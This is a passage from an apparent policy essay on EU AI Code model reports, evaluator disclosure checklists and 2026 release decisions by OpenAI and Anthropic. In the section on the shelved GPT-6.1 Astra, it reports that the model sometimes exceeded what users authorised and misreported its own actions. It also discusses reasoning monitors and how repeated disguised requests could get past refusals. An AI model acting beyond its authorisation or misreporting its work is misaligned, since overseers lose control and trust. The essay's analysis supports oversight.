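The Code already requires part of such a list. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the cyberattack example, one such condition might be that somebody gets the model to exploit 20 flaws. If that happened, the developer would have to update its report. The signatory must also describe how it made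 the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

Measure 7.3 requires the report to contain all the results relevant to a systemic risk and to explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and what access it gave evaluators. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

The report also includes the random samples from each relevant evaluation, at least five, but these can miss a rare event. If a model attacked a real server in one of 50 runs, five random samples would have only a 10 per cent chance of including that run. The Code therefore also requires the report to include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so a developer can't leave out a run that alarmed its staff just because it wasn't sampled.

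The timing is less satisfactory, because the AI Office receives the report by the day of release and may have no time to check anything beforehand. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime it must submit an interim report, which has to give its reasons for proceeding under Measure 7.2 but need not include the test results under Measure 7.3. Officials could therefore have the developer's conclusion for three weeks without the evidence for it. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, any fault officials find after that will be very hard to correct.

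Evaluators need a similar standard for their own reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist under which evaluators report who they are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations, and give "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make a result out of date, such as further training of the model.

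Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this evaluators already report by scoring 20 reports by developers and outside organisations on leading models from 2023 to 2025. A report got 0 for leaving out an item, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it comprehensively, and the average was 0.86.

| Item | Reports that covered it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12, none of them comprehensively |
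| Access, computing and time available | 7 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Obsolescence criteria | 0 |

Several of these gaps would prevent a regulator from checking the safety margin. For example, if a report leaves out how much time and computing power the testers had, nobody can estimate how much higher the score might have been with more of either. Even documents from a single company can be inconsistent, as four from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44.

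The scores measure how much the reports disclose, not how good the evaluations were, and the three-point scale is coarse. All 20 reports also predate the Code, and the AI Office receives more information than developers publish. No comparable scoring of 2026 reports seems to have appeared, although Kaur's smaller review of nine documents that year also found that exact counts were rare. Longer reports also won't help much if nobody in government can use them. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and heard that policymakers mostly read evaluation reports at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge.

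### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show most of these steps in practice. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

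On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The tests were preliminary, but OpenAI acted as though they might be right. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and used other software to monitor the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent.

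By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Because Astra's score on ExploitBench may be inflated, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

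The weakest step in OpenAI's reasoning is the inference from two well-protected systems to the "many" in the definition. OpenAI doesn't say how many would be enough, so another company could have looked at the same evidence and placed Astra one level lower. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which is hard to fault on safety grounds. But a tier whose definition depends on "many" is barely measurable in the sense of Measure 4.1. If Critical is also the top level of OpenAI's scale, the company would have to define a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that has not been reached.

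OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite the designation, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities at first to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The decision to release therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, such as filters and the monitoring of suspicious accounts.

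### A model that OpenAI withheld

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, this time because of a propensity problem. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

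OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. As a result, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits.

The case is good evidence that a poor result can stop a release, even one with obvious commercial value. It is less useful as a precedent because OpenAI hasn't published the standard a model must meet. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. If OpenAI later releases a model it considers good enough, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

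### One threshold reached, the next not

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarizes its system cards, reports that the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher one. Claude Opus 5 was also at CB-1, but Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which restrict some biological research that people could use for good or harm. Anthropic added this protection without waiting for the model to reach the higher threshold, which is sensible when a model may be close to it.

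In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers examined a similar finding about another recent Anthropic model. They agree that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but find the evidence thin. The decision depended mostly on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a task on designing RNA sequences, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources. Anthropic also disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

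A large safety margin could make up for some of this. Without one, "below CB-2" may mean only that a few experts, using a modest budget, didn't see the model cross the threshold.

### What the law required

None of these consequences came directly from a statute. In its posts of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI justifies its actions by its own framework and mentions no legal duty.

| Decision | Consequence | Who chose the threshold and the consequence |
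|---|---|---|
| Astra may be Critical | OpenAI paused some work and tightened security | OpenAI |
| Astra is Critical | OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards and limited access | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority | OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 only | Anthropic released it with extra biology safeguards | Anthropic |

The law can still turn a company's promise into a duty. California's SB 53 does this for published frameworks, and Measure 4.2 of the Code does much the same when a signatory itself finds a risk unacceptable. In both cases the company has to keep to its threshold but can choose where to set it.

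### Who should bear the uncertainty

"Cannot rule out" is a common result, and companies have responded to it in different ways. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a higher risk level for biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards for that level, according to its *System card* (2025). OpenAI also acted on the more worrying possibility with Astra. In June 2026, however, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as below the CB-2 threshold, even though it called that finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

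There is a strong case for treating an ambiguous result as a bad one, so that the developer bears the uncertainty. The developer profits from the release, while most of the harm would fall on other people. It can also reduce the uncertainty by testing more, which a hospital can't do. Allowing release after an ambiguous result would also reward developers for running small studies, which often give ambiguous results, as the invented uplift study of laboratory novices did.

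One objection to strict release rules is that they delay useful work. A model that can find flaws can also help a hospital repair them, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow some legitimate defensive work. No test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so a rule that requires developers to do so could block releases indefinitely. It could also penalise candour, because a developer that admits it "cannot rule out" a danger would face restrictions, while a competitor that ran a lax test and reported "no evidence of danger" would not.

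These objections are better arguments about the form of the rule than about who should bear the burden. A regulator can treat a clean result from a lax test as ambiguous too, which removes the advantage of testing badly. It can also require restricted access instead of a ban while testing continues. OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra lasted 25 days, and the cautious assumption turned out to be correct. One case doesn't show how much harm caution does when the suspicion is wrong, but a delay of a few weeks is usually easier to reverse than a release. The developer of a model that anyone will be able to download should have to resolve the doubt before releasing it.

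European law so far divides the burden of proof awkwardly. The Code puts it on the developer, which must find the risk acceptable before proceeding, but the developer also judges whether it has met that burden. If the AI Office disagrees and urgently wants to keep the model off the market, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A legislature could shift more of the burden to the developer by treating a seriously inadequate justification as a breach in itself. The regulator would then have to show only that the developer's reasoning had a serious gap, such as an untested route into a hospital, not that the model was dangerous.
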